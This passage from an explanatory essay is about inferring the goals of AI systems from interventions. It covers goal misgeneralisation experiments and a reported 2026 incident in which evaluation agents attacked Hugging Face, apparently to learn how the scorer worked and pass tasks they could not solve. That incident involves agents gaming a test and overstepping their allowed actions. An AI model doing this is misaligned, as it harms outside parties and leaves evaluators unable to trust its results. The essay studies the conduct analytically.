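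Results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and equally or less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on hard questions was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks came closer to the right target, but their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

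The measurements support this conclusion less well than they support the finding about long reasoning. A model that consistently gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question may be mistaken about chemistry rather than pursuing a wrong aim. Inconsistent errors can also come from a stable criterion. Suppose a model chooses the right one of two options in 90 per cent of runs and the wrong one in the rest. With squared errors, the bias term is 0.02 and the variance 0.18, so error-incoherence is 0.9. But if the model chooses the wrong option always and only when a certain phrase appears in its context, its errors are completely predictable, and error-incoherence within the runs containing that phrase is 0.

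The maze network's behaviour depended on the layout, but anyone who ignored the layout would think that it went to the cheese about 71 per cent of the time and otherwise made random mistakes. In the multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues varied the sample questions that came before each problem, so some of the variance they found may also have been a response to context. They point out that their tasks had no serious flaw in what training rewarded. When developers do reward the wrong thing, Hägele and colleagues expect consistent errors to matter more as models improve. In CoinRun, however, an agent learned a consistent wrong aim even though the reward was correct.

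### A judgement of motive

Outside the laboratory, investigators often have to infer an agent's aim after it has acted. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI first reported that they did so to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding how the automatic scorer worked, in order to get a passing score on tasks that many of the agents could not solve.

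The main evidence for this is that the agents already had a way to work out the answers. They believed, apparently wrongly, that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. The answer keys had therefore lost most of their value to the agents before the attack began, but they attacked anyway. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a first-person account of the investigation, describes the same change of mind, as the author had thought the agents were after the answer keys until it turned out that they didn't need them.

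This is good evidence against the first explanation, because an agent that wanted only the answers would have had no reason to continue. It is weaker evidence for the second. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents, and about 1,300 transcripts that included their written reasoning. But they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and they call their answers preliminary. Written reasoning may also leave out what influenced a choice. The word "primarily" also allows for other motives, so an agent that joined late might have done so mainly because others had asked it to.

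METR could have made the judgement firmer with a controlled comparison. In a closed simulation, an experimenter could tell some agents that the scorer grades only the answer, and tell others that it also checks the method. If only the first group lost interest in how the scorer works, that interest would depend on how useful the knowledge was for passing the test. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of serious incidents to examine which motives were behind them and how training and deployment produced those motives. Such comparisons could help answer both questions.

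### How to state an attribution

A useful attribution includes a criterion, the contexts in which it operates, its weight against competing criteria, and the intervention that revealed it. For example, "the agent wants to reach the end of the level" would become "in levels like those it trained on, the agent selects moves because they take it to the right, and the coin has far less influence, if any". The attribution would also include the interventions that showed this, which were moving the coin and opening the end wall.

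The weight can often be given as odds. When two routes were equally short, the language model that Arghal and colleagues tested preferred the one with a useless key on it. If the model would otherwise have chosen evenly, the key made that route about twice as likely as the other. This figure applies only when reaching the key takes no extra steps.

| System | Criterion | Contexts | Weight against rivals | Intervention |
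|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | Move right | Levels like those in training | Far more than the coin | Moving the coin; opening the end wall |
| Maze network | Reach the cheese | Mainly mazes where the cheese is close in a straight line | Beats the old location in about 71% of mazes | Moving the cheese |
| Sokoban agent | Follow the represented route | Levels with a short and a long route | Beats the shorter route in 56% to 99% of attempts | Changing the network's activity |
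| GPT-OSS-20B | Collect keys | Mazes with a useless key | About 2 to 1 when the key costs nothing | Adding a key to one of two equal routes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard version | Carry on as before, or follow the messages | Trading after 15 steps towards profit | Beats a rewritten system prompt, if the model noticed it | Rewriting the prompt |
| Agents in the Hugging Face attack | Learn how the scorer works | Tasks they could not solve | "Primarily", in METR's judgement | None |

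The entries differ in how much they establish. For the Sokoban agent, the researchers changed what they claim selects the moves. For the maze network, they moved the cheese, but the evidence for the role of distance is a correlation across mazes. The entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists two criteria because the experiment did not separate them. For the Hugging Face agents, the last column is empty, so the attribution is still a hypothesis, though a well-supported one. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* likewise proposes interventions as the way to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with a mechanism that stores them.

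A researcher can also tell when an attribution of this form has gone out of date. Further training can change the weights, and a longer record or a new system prompt can change the context, so the researcher has to repeat the intervention before relying on the old result. Most of the language models in these experiments date from 2025, and their developers have since released more capable ones. The same methods work on the newer models, but may give different weights from those in the table.
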